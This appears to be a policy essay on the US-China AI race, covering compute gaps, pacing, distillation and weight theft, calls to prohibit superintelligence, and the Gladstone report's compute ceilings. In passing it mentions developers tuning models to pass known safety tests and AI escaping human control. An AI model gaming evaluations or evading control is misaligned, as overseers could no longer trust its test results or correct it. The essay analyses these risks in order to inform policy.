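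Such estimates depend on the test, since the models differ in many ways. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it claimed was comparable to the best American models. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it was probably China's most capable model. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum 2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. But these votes may not reflect how well a model would handle a task that takes a day. Comparisons of public models also leave out whatever American labs have not yet released.

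Estimates of the American lead in total compute agree fairly well. Wang gives the United States about seven times as much as China, and Forethought, a research nonprofit, estimates nine. In November 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten. Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds. This overstates China's position if its chips spend more time idle, and understates it if its engineers get more out of each chip. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on China in April 2026, described how Alibaba and Moonshot store each number in their models in only four bits, which saves memory and computing power but somewhat reduces quality. American labs use similar methods.

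Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows China's compute gap at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, estimates that the site has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* puts its compute at about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Horinger therefore uses 18% as much power as Colossus 2 and gets about two-fifths as much computing from each watt. The restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis believes reached China would draw nearly nine times as much power as Horinger.

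The gap in chip production is even larger. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. CFR similarly estimated that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

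Nvidia makes 200 times as much computing power as Huawei, but the United States has only nine times as much as China, probably because Chinese companies have relied heavily on foreign chips, which they bought before the controls, bought legally since then or smuggled in. For the next few years, the compute gap will therefore depend more on how well Washington enforces the controls than on how fast Huawei improves.

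Huawei's chips also come with worse software. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI called it bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Running finished models on Huawei's chips has become easier. In December 2026 TechNode reported, in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, that newer Huawei chips were already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek.

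### Could the United States slow down and stay ahead?

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but argued that total compute was the more important advantage. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for Forethought, used the same idea to defend pacing. It assumed that pacing would make AI safer and asked only what the United States would lose by it. One way to pace would be to cap the compute that labs use for research, while companies continue to sell and use AI.

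The United States has nine times China's compute, but many companies share it. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if both labs' AI is equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. These figures fit a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

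By that rule, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with 29% of its own compute. If it instead used twice the Chinese lab's compute, it could do research about 1.4 times as fast and still have over 40% of its compute left for safety and security. American companies could also run far more AI than Chinese ones. If China put half its compute into research and American labs together used the same amount for theirs, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have half a unit, a 17-fold difference.

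Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays, though one lab's experience isn't enough to tell how often it would.

He considers several ways the argument could fail. China might pool its compute in one project while American labs went on competing. If, for example, four American companies shared the country's compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as a Chinese project that used all of China's, and by the square-root rule each would do research 1.5 times as fast. The American advantage would be smaller, but it would remain. It would be more likely to disappear if export controls failed while the United States was slowing down, because Chinese labs could then buy or rent the compute they lacked.

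Parrack's argument is weakest where it converts compute into research speed. If a leading American lab were already 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, its lead would grow by almost eleven months of Chinese progress every year. The United States had about ten times China's compute in late 2025, yet a year later its models are only six to nine months ahead. Parrack could reply that compute counts for more as AI takes over research, so the effect is just beginning, and that Chinese labs keep up by copying American ones. Both may be true, but if copying can cancel a large advantage in compute, that advantage doesn't guarantee a lead.

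Others have reached similar conclusions but added conditions. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, from the conservative think tank AEI, called for any slowdown to come with a serious effort to secure restraint from China. IFP proposed slowing only the kinds of automated research that cross a set danger threshold, and moving the freed resources into safety work or wider use of AI. Wider use would benefit the Pentagon, whose leaders complain more about slow AI adoption than about a shortage of new models.

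### What copying and theft do to the lead

How long the United States can slow its research without losing its lead depends partly on China's speed. Suppose the United States leads by L months and does research at a fraction f of its full speed for T months, while China continues at the full US speed. The lead shrinks to L − (1 − f)T months. If the lead is six months, working at half speed for six months would leave three months, and doing so for a year would use up the whole lead.

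The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are illustrative, and a minus sign means that China is ahead.

| Assumption about China | Lead after six months at full speed | Lead after six months at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| It works alone, as fast as the United States can | 6 months | 3 months |
| A chip shortage makes its research slower by Parrack's factor of 1.9 | 8.8 months | 5.8 months |
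| Half its progress comes from copying American work | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| Half its progress comes from the outputs of new American models, and American labs stop releasing them | 9 months | 6 months |
| It steals the best American model after three months | 0 months | −1.5 months |

If Parrack's estimate is right, the United States would lose almost no ground to China by moving at half speed, because the chip shortage already limits Chinese labs to about half speed. It would still give up the three months it would have gained by racing.

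Copying also means that the United States would lose less of its lead by pacing its own models. If half of China's progress comes from American work, China slows down when the United States does. *America First* made this argument after Moonshot's release, drawing on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what had made the Chinese model so good. It concluded that pacing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The effect might be delayed, because a country six months behind still has existing work to copy.

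The most discussed form of copying is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher." They need only the teacher's outputs, so chip controls do not directly stop them. A joint report published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

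Distillation still requires a good model to start from and the compute to build that model. Elbaum cited a 2023 Stanford project that imitated a stronger model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford researchers started from Llama, so the $600 paid only for the final stage of training. Distillation is also a better way to approach the leader than to pass it. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that American companies and the government were cracking down on methods that Chinese labs had long relied on.

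American labs could protect their lead by keeping their best models private for longer. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside the labs and get a period of exclusive access before each important release. Holding models back in this way would make distillation harder and help the military, but it wouldn't reduce the danger that worries Amodei if fast research continued in private.

Theft is the most serious threat to the lead. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Parrack, citing earlier work by RAND, wrote that frontier labs were not on track to secure their weights against a determined state. If China stole the best model, the American lead in capability could disappear at once, and China would then move ahead if the United States stayed at half speed. Racing wouldn't prevent theft, since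 a faster lab is a more attractive target.

Parrack therefore counts better security among the benefits of pacing. In the table's terms, if six months at half speed prevented a theft, a lead of three months would remain, whereas a theft during six months at full speed would leave no lead. But the labs would have to use the time for security, and they could begin many of the improvements they need without slowing down. Chip controls would still matter after a theft, because China would need chips to run the stolen model and could run fewer copies with fewer chips.

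## Retired officials who want superintelligence prohibited or tightly limited

A longer lead over China helps most if the United States can eventually use it to safely build superintelligence. Some retired officials doubt that anyone knows how to build it safely, and a few have asked for a ban. The best known are Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

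### The Statement on Superintelligence

Both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. The institute had also organized the 2023 letter whose signatories asked for a six-month pause. The institute's press release for the statement is now dated March 2026, but Fortune (2025) covered the statement on the day it came out.

The signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in." The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call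 for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines it more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at most such tasks. A model could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, so a law based on the looser definition would take effect sooner.

The organizers wanted a politically mixed list, and the signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* described the inclusion of conservatives as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House was loosening limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures by mid-2026, but anyone can sign, so the total doesn't measure opinion among security officials.

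### The security officials who signed

At least four signers held national security posts in the executive branch:

- Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2007 to 2011, under Presidents Bush and Obama.
- Rice was ambassador to the United Nations from 2009 to 2013 and then national security adviser until January 2017. She returned under President Biden to run domestic policy and left in May 2023.
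- Jon Wolfsthal was a special assistant to Obama and a senior director on the National Security Council staff, where he worked on arms control.
- Mark Beall was the Defense Department's director of AI strategy and policy.

Bannon, who briefly sat on the National Security Council's main committee in 2017, brings the count to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement himself, also lists Don Beyer among the signers in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Beyer is a serving Democratic congressman from Virginia and a former ambassador to Switzerland. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* adds seven former members of Congress. Neither that newsletter nor the press release names a former head of an intelligence agency.

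Mullen and Rice do not appear to have explained publicly why they signed. The press release quotes about a dozen signers but neither of them. Mullen's signature alone doesn't show whether he fears human extinction, an accident with a military system, or something else.

Rice at least repeated the demand in March 2026, when she endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains the same prohibition in almost the same words. The declaration also calls for off-switches on powerful systems and independent review before companies develop highly autonomous ones. Another clause would forbid systems designed to "autonomously self-improve." Read strictly, it could restrict the automation of AI research that the leading labs are already pursuing, long before anyone builds superintelligence. Her second signature, on a longer and more demanding text, suggests that she did not sign the first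 casually.

Wolfsthal did give reasons, writing that a technology that could be smarter than humanity and just as lethal "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control. He called this technology AGI, though his description is closer to superintelligence. The statement would prohibit building it, but Wolfsthal may have asked for less, because "unleashed" could mean released rather than built.

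Beall commented that when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers, "prudence demands we listen." His argument is only as good as the judgment of the people he cites. Beall (2025) had told the House committee on China in June 2025 that the United States was in two races. One was with China for a commercial, military and geopolitical edge, which he considered a familiar kind of contest. He described the other, toward superintelligence, as "humanity against time and our own creation." An official who thinks this way can want to beat China at almost everything in AI and still want nobody to reach superintelligence.

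### What a signature commits them to

Signing commits a person to very little for now. Hardin wrote that the signers were calling for controllable tools in fields such as health and energy "rather than slowing down AI development." A signer could support chip controls, and also Hegseth's plans for military AI as long as none of them led to superintelligence. In the short run, the prohibition might restrict the labs less than Amodei's pacing, which would apply to models well short of superintelligence.

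Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz, who also signed, took it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under present conditions. He pointed out that the statement's loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect development in that time.

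That was in October 2025. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a ban could interfere with the labs' work much sooner than those critics expected.

The signers did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how large a majority would count as public buy-in. The institute's poll, released the same day, found 64% of American adults against developing superintelligence for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* broke this figure down into 34% who wanted confirmation first that people could control superhuman AI and 30% who thought it should never be developed, and who would have to change their minds or be overruled for development to go ahead.

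The text also doesn't mention China, verification or a start date for the ban. A signer could believe that the United States should stop alone, or only under a treaty with inspections, and Mullen and Rice might disagree about this.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September 2026 bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry. The statement's signers asked for a ban that could end, so their signatures do not commit them to supporting this bill.

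### Former officials who go part of the way

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's early attempt to have AI analyze drone video, and then became the first head of its Joint AI Center. He thinks the institutions that build and buy military AI are bad at finding out whether it works, though he has not rejected the technology.

Shanahan made this case in September 2026, in a foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security practitioners. He wrote it with Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey. Drawing on the Pentagon's early experience, they wrote that "the algorithms fail exactly where the data is dirtiest," where testing falls short and where the stakes are highest. They advised the labs to build up testing, inside and outside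 government, "rather than pouring resources into the capability race everyone is already running." They warned that companies that ship faster without that testing will find out what was wrong only afterwards.

They did not ask for a ban or a limit on how capable models may become. They also wanted the armed forces to redesign how they fight around AI, which does not suggest they wanted the Pentagon to slow down. Their advice is closest to the testing rung of the ladder of restraint, although labs that followed it would have less money and fewer people for building stronger models. The advice also runs against recent policy, since Hegseth halved the Pentagon's independent testing office in 2025.

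The Future of Life Institute backed both the statement and the survey that contains the foreword, though the think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. In March, Reiner had gone further than the foreword by endorsing the declaration that Rice also signed.

Shanahan also contributed a comment to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt. He was skeptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but allowed that this might be a failure of imagination on his part. He thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

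Other former officials were warmer about the book. Wolfsthal found its case compelling and called on governments to act together. Fiona Hill, who handled Russia on the National Security Council staff in Trump's first term, called it serious and read it as a plea to step back from self-destruction. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary of homeland security, was more guarded, telling readers they need not accept its predictions or remedies to find it worthwhile. Publishers print comments like these to sell books, so the comments are better evidence that these officials take the danger seriously than that they want AI development to stop.

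Two open letters call for less than a prohibition. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Beall signed it, as did Andy Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. The statement required little of its signers, and Altman and Amodei signed it too.

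The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which about 200 politicians and scientists launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. It suggested some, such as designing biological weapons, but left the choice to governments. An official could support banning such uses without wanting any limit on how capable AI becomes.

### Why the signers are mostly retired

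One explanation is that retired officials are free to say what they think. A serving official who signed in October 2025 would have publicly contradicted the administration's views. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fearmongering after one of its executives warned about the risks.

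But freedom from office can't explain why these particular people signed, because many former officials use the same freedom to argue for racing China. Condoleezza Rice, who left office as secretary of state in 2009, said "We absolutely have to win this race" in Fox News' *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*, though she too wanted caution about the technology's downsides. The twenty former officials and experts who protested the H20 sales also asked for tougher competition with China.

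A less flattering explanation is that the signers no longer see classified intelligence. This is somewhat persuasive for Mullen, who retired in 2011, before the methods behind today's AI became dominant. Any classified information he had about China's technology is long out of date. Susan Rice worked in the White House until 2023, but on domestic policy.

Jake Sullivan, who had full access to intelligence until January 2025, took a middle course. While in office, he called for more urgency in adopting AI and started a dialogue with China about AI's risks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. His position fits the explanation that recent intelligence made officials more worried about China. Condoleezza Rice is a counterexample, because she wants to race even though she has been away from the intelligence longer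 than Mullen has.

Secret intelligence could show how far China has got and whether it would cheat. It is probably much less useful for judging whether anyone can control a superintelligence, because the best evidence on that comes from the labs and much of it is public. Given the time and some technical help, an official who left government years ago can follow that evidence about as well as a serving one.

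Four signers are too few to test either explanation properly. The constraints of office seem to explain better why serving officials are missing from the list, but that doesn't show that they privately agree with the signers.

### Whether a ban would favor cheaters

The main objection is that a ban nobody can enforce would stop only the countries that obeyed it, and the first to cheat would have superintelligence to itself. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House that summer, made a version of this argument when the statement came out. As Mowshowitz relays it, someone will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless there is global coordination, which would require an authority powerful enough to stop everyone. Ball feared that authority too, and he thought people would be uncomfortable signing any workable version of the policy.

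Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor." Ball answered, correctly, that child labor laws are far easier to enforce. The comparison supports only the point that people may state a goal before they have a plan. Tegmark told CBS News that he hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. That might restrain American companies, but it would not stop anyone abroad from cheating.

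Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed, offered a better reply, arguing that neither country wins by building something much smarter than itself that it cannot control. If he is right, cheating would gain a country nothing, and a government that understood this would have little reason to try. But a government that believes it can keep control when others can't would still have a reason to cheat. The argument therefore depends on leaders in both countries sharing the signers' fear, and the declared purpose of the statement was to make such fears more widely known.

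Harris also cited an understanding between Xi Jinping and Biden that he said kept AI out of nuclear command and control. The precedent is narrower than his description. Shanahan and Reiner noted that American policy reserves the launch decision itself for humans, while AI is spreading through the systems that detect attacks and advise commanders. Giving up superintelligence would also be much harder, because both governments may want it, whereas neither wanted to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch.

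Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also supports the statement. He said at an event transcribed by Pekingnology that nobody yet has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked him about the proposed prohibition. State media were at least willing to discuss the idea, though Zeng cannot commit his government to it.

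## What government-commissioned reports recommended

Two reports funded by the U.S. government in 2024 gave conflicting advice about AGI. In March, Gladstone AI, a consultancy paid by the State Department, published a plan for Congress to ban training models above a compute limit. In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress funds, urged Congress to fund a race to AGI. Both groups thought AGI might be close enough to plan for.

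### The State Department's contract

Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing officials on AI since 2021. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that, according to the brothers, many officials agreed the risks were significant but thought another team was responsible for dealing with them. The brothers eventually found a receptive office in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The bureau invited bids for a report in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

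The story suggests that some officials privately worried about AI before the public did. But it comes from two men whose business was briefing officials about AI, and an official risks little by agreeing with a briefer.

The third author was Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Over thirteen months, the three spoke to more than 200 people in government, the labs and elsewhere. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said they also had government experts on weapons of mass destruction look for flaws in the recommendations. The first page states that the plan does not reflect the government's views.

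The report warned that people could use AI as a weapon and that developers could lose control of it. Its companion study, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), named three abilities that AI might gain within three years: carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design biological weapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents. It said AI would very likely show at least some of these. The three years ended in November 2026, and the forecast has held up fairly well, given the summer's incidents with agents and Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos.

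The Gladstone report's evidence from inside the labs was weaker. Experts there put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4% and 20%, according to Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The report acknowledges that these estimates were informal and probably biased. Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), found the general picture believable but thought it would not persuade a skeptic. A few alarming quotations from 200 interviews might have come from the most worried people, and he wanted to know what share of the staff agreed with them.

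### The plan

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, organized their recommendations into five "lines of effort":

1. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers and tighten controls on the chip supply chain.
2. Agencies would train their staff, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans for AI emergencies.
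3. The government would pay for research on AI safety and develop standards.
4. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license AI development, and would make developers liable for harm.
5. The United States would seek to put the safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to check compliance, and would control the supply chain together with its allies.

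The early steps were meant to allow time for the later ones. The report measured that time by a "breakout timeline," a concept borrowed from nuclear arms control. It is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model that equals the best existing one. In the report's example, regulators would try to keep the timeline for a model like GPT-4 at 18 months or more, even under worst-case assumptions.

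This is a strict limit. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. About 1,100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could do that in 18 months, and 2,200 could do it in nine. Regulators would therefore have to keep anyone without permission from assembling much more than a thousand good chips, and that number would fall once better training methods reduced the compute needed.

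### How the compute limits would have worked

The fourth line of effort contained the compute limits. The report sorted models into four tiers by training compute and gave example thresholds for each. The table adds the number of chips needed to reach each threshold in 100 days at the speed above, and the thresholds that Mowshowitz considered more realistic.

| Tier | Example threshold (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Main consequence | Mowshowitz's alternative |
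|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Under 29 | Little or no regulation | None |
| 2 | 10^23 | 29 | Developers must test the model's abilities | 10^24 |
| 3 | 10^24 | 290 | Developers need approval and must keep the weights secure | 10^25 at the lowest, more likely 10^26 |
| 4 | 10^25 | 2,900 | Nobody may train the model for now | 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 |

The agency could raise the ceiling as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. A model could also enter Tier 3 by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

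The authors chose compute as their main measure partly because they distrusted safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models*, they warned that a developer who knows the questions can adjust a model to pass. It is harder to hide a few thousand chips. Their companion survey had called training the least risky stage of a model's life and rated deployment much more dangerous. A limit on training can still make sense, because it applies while only the developer has the model. After somebody publishes or steals the weights, a regulator can do little about how people use them.

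For the same reason, the report recommended that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violators. It also suggested that the agency might block the publication of research that makes training more efficient. It conceded that this could hurt American companies and might be unworkable.

In an emergency, officials could suspend a developer's license, order precautions or halt AI work generally. Developers could sue for their losses if the order was unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked calling these "emergency powers" but thought the government needed some way to make a company stop.

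### What the ceiling would cover now

TIME described the example ceiling as just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Mowshowitz took a figure of 10^25 operations from a chart in the full plan, which would put the ceiling at about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. On his reading, it would have been illegal to train GPT-4, which millions of people were already using.

By 2026 the difference hardly mattered. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology blog, reported that in April Epoch AI had found 12 notable models above 10^25 operations, which is probably an undercount. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold. It presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk and gives the developer extra duties, but it does not forbid the training.

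The leading labs seldom publish how much compute they use for their newest models. The Gladstone survey found that compute for leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. If that rate held after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the largest models of late 2026 took about 3 × 10^27 operations, or 300 times the example ceiling. This estimate may be too high. According to a remark quoted on Willison's blog, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, did not count as a 10^26 model, but that later models would be much bigger.

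Spending has grown fast enough to allow much larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending goes toward serving customers.

Even on a low estimate, the example ceiling would ban nearly every frontier model now on sale. If the trend is right, the largest would also exceed 10^27, which Mowshowitz in 2024 considered the lowest sensible ceiling. China could reach 10^25 without a giant data center. Its Horinger site could do so in under four days, and even the roughly 760 chips that a Chinese company may rent from one data center without a license could do so in about a year.

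### Objections and replies

The State Department confirmed to CNN that it had commissioned the plan but repeated that the plan did not represent the government's views. The White House pointed to Biden's executive order on AI, which set no limit on training runs. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS told TIME that a ban on training was "extremely unlikely" without "some kind of exogenous shock."

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was less critical. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), he saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also real threats, and he thought its plan was good.

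The proposal to restrict weights would have affected Meta more than any other large American company. Meta was about to release an open model expected to rival GPT-4, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued that openness makes AI safer. Allen saw the problem with open models but wondered whether their developers would just move to Europe. Edouard Harris said the authors had spent a long time looking for an alternative to this recommendation. They kept it because users can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model, and nobody can recall the model once it is released. The ban would probably have faced a challenge on free speech grounds, since American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech.

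The most persistent technical objection is that a fixed compute ceiling weakens as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after three years a developer who stayed just under 10^25 operations could build a model that would originally have taken 2.7 × 10^26, about 13 times GPT-4's compute. A legal limit would also give researchers a strong reason to find such methods. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law journal article, raises the same problem for existing rules, because labs have already trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones.

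The Gladstone report had already warned that controlling AI through compute could become impractical if the trend went far enough. LawAI, a legal research group, still considers training compute the best single criterion available because regulators can measure and verify it. But the group thinks a law may soon stop covering the systems it was written for unless someone keeps updating it. Updating a ceiling that permits less over time means lowering it, and each reduction would outlaw products that companies had planned to sell.

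Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that all the thresholds illustrated how to calculate a consistent set of limits and that none was a recommendation. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. Both were right, but the choice of example matters because a plan that needs a ceiling near 10^25 to achieve its 18 months is much more drastic than one that can work at 10^27.

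Mowshowitz also asked why China would join a treaty that let America and its allies build what others could not. With a very low limit on AI development at home, the United States would also have trouble getting far enough ahead to make China's consent unnecessary. On competitiveness, the report argued that most AI companies would be unaffected and that better security would help America, because a rival that steals models gets the benefit of American research for free.

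### What became of the recommendations

Congress has not enacted a compute ceiling or created the licensing agency, but in January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights as well as chips. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the rule could have reached frontier models anywhere in the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

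The restrictions on open weights fared worse. In July 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that there was "not sufficient evidence" to justify them, though it wanted the government to keep the option of imposing them later. A year later Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged open models, according to AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump's plan also backed safety research and testing, so parts of the Gladstone plan survived even though he rejected its main idea.

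Licensing has since returned in another form. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." It also wrote that three states had passed frontier safety laws and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger or who would measure it.

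This looks like the exogenous shock that Allen had in mind, but the government responded by controlling releases. The Gladstone ceiling would have applied earlier, to training. A company barred from releasing a model can still train it and use it for its own research, and the model can still be stolen.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China commission published its annual report on November 19, 2024, with 32 recommendations. The first, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority.

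The commission described AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task," which is closer to what most people now call superintelligence. The commission was therefore asking Congress to race toward roughly the technology that Mullen and Susan Rice asked governments to prohibit a year later.

The commissioners offered little evidence for such an expensive proposal. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, they described the United States and China as "neck and neck," but they meant critical technologies in general, and the leader varied by technology. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security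 Review Commission pushes* reproduces his remark. His claim is a reasonable reading of history, but it doesn't show that China had a national project to build AGI, that private American companies were about to lose to it, or that anyone could control the result.

The comparison with the atomic bomb supports the commission's proposal less than it appears to. Fear of a German bomb drove the original project, but work continued after American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. A government that starts a crash program on a mistaken view of its rival may find it hard to stop. Some security scholars also argue on game-theoretic grounds that a national AGI project would make the United States less safe. The Washington Times (2024) presented the proposal as a way to surpass anything China had created, which assumes that the winner could use what it had built.

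Each body's job probably influenced its advice. The State Department bureau exists to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, and its contractor proposed a nonproliferation regime. The commission, which Congress created to monitor competition with China, proposed a way to win. Congress has not set up the program the commission proposed. Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in November 2025, but his order on it was about using AI for scientific research.

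### Why the Harris brothers turned to security

In April 2025 the Harris brothers published a second study, this time without Beall. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a national project would require. Much of it is about protecting data centers and labs from spies and saboteurs. It covers physical security, hardware and software suppliers, staff screening, and the signals that computers give off, from which an eavesdropper may be able to recover information. One chapter deals with controlling the AI itself, and others with who would own, pay for and command the project.

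The authors were already worried about theft in 2024, when many technical staff told them privately that their labs could not withstand a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker. The first plan treated security as one of many conditions for a license. The second put it first, because if a rival stole the weights, the government would have funded the rival's superintelligence as well as its own. A national project would also attract sabotage, which some strategists want to use as an alternative to limits.

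Biden's executive order was also gone, and a proposal for a domestic licensing agency had little chance in Washington. A proposal to protect American AI from Chinese spies could appeal both to officials who wanted to race and to those who wanted to slow down. The brothers were still interested in agreements with China. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, they discussed what would have to be in place before the two countries could cooperate.

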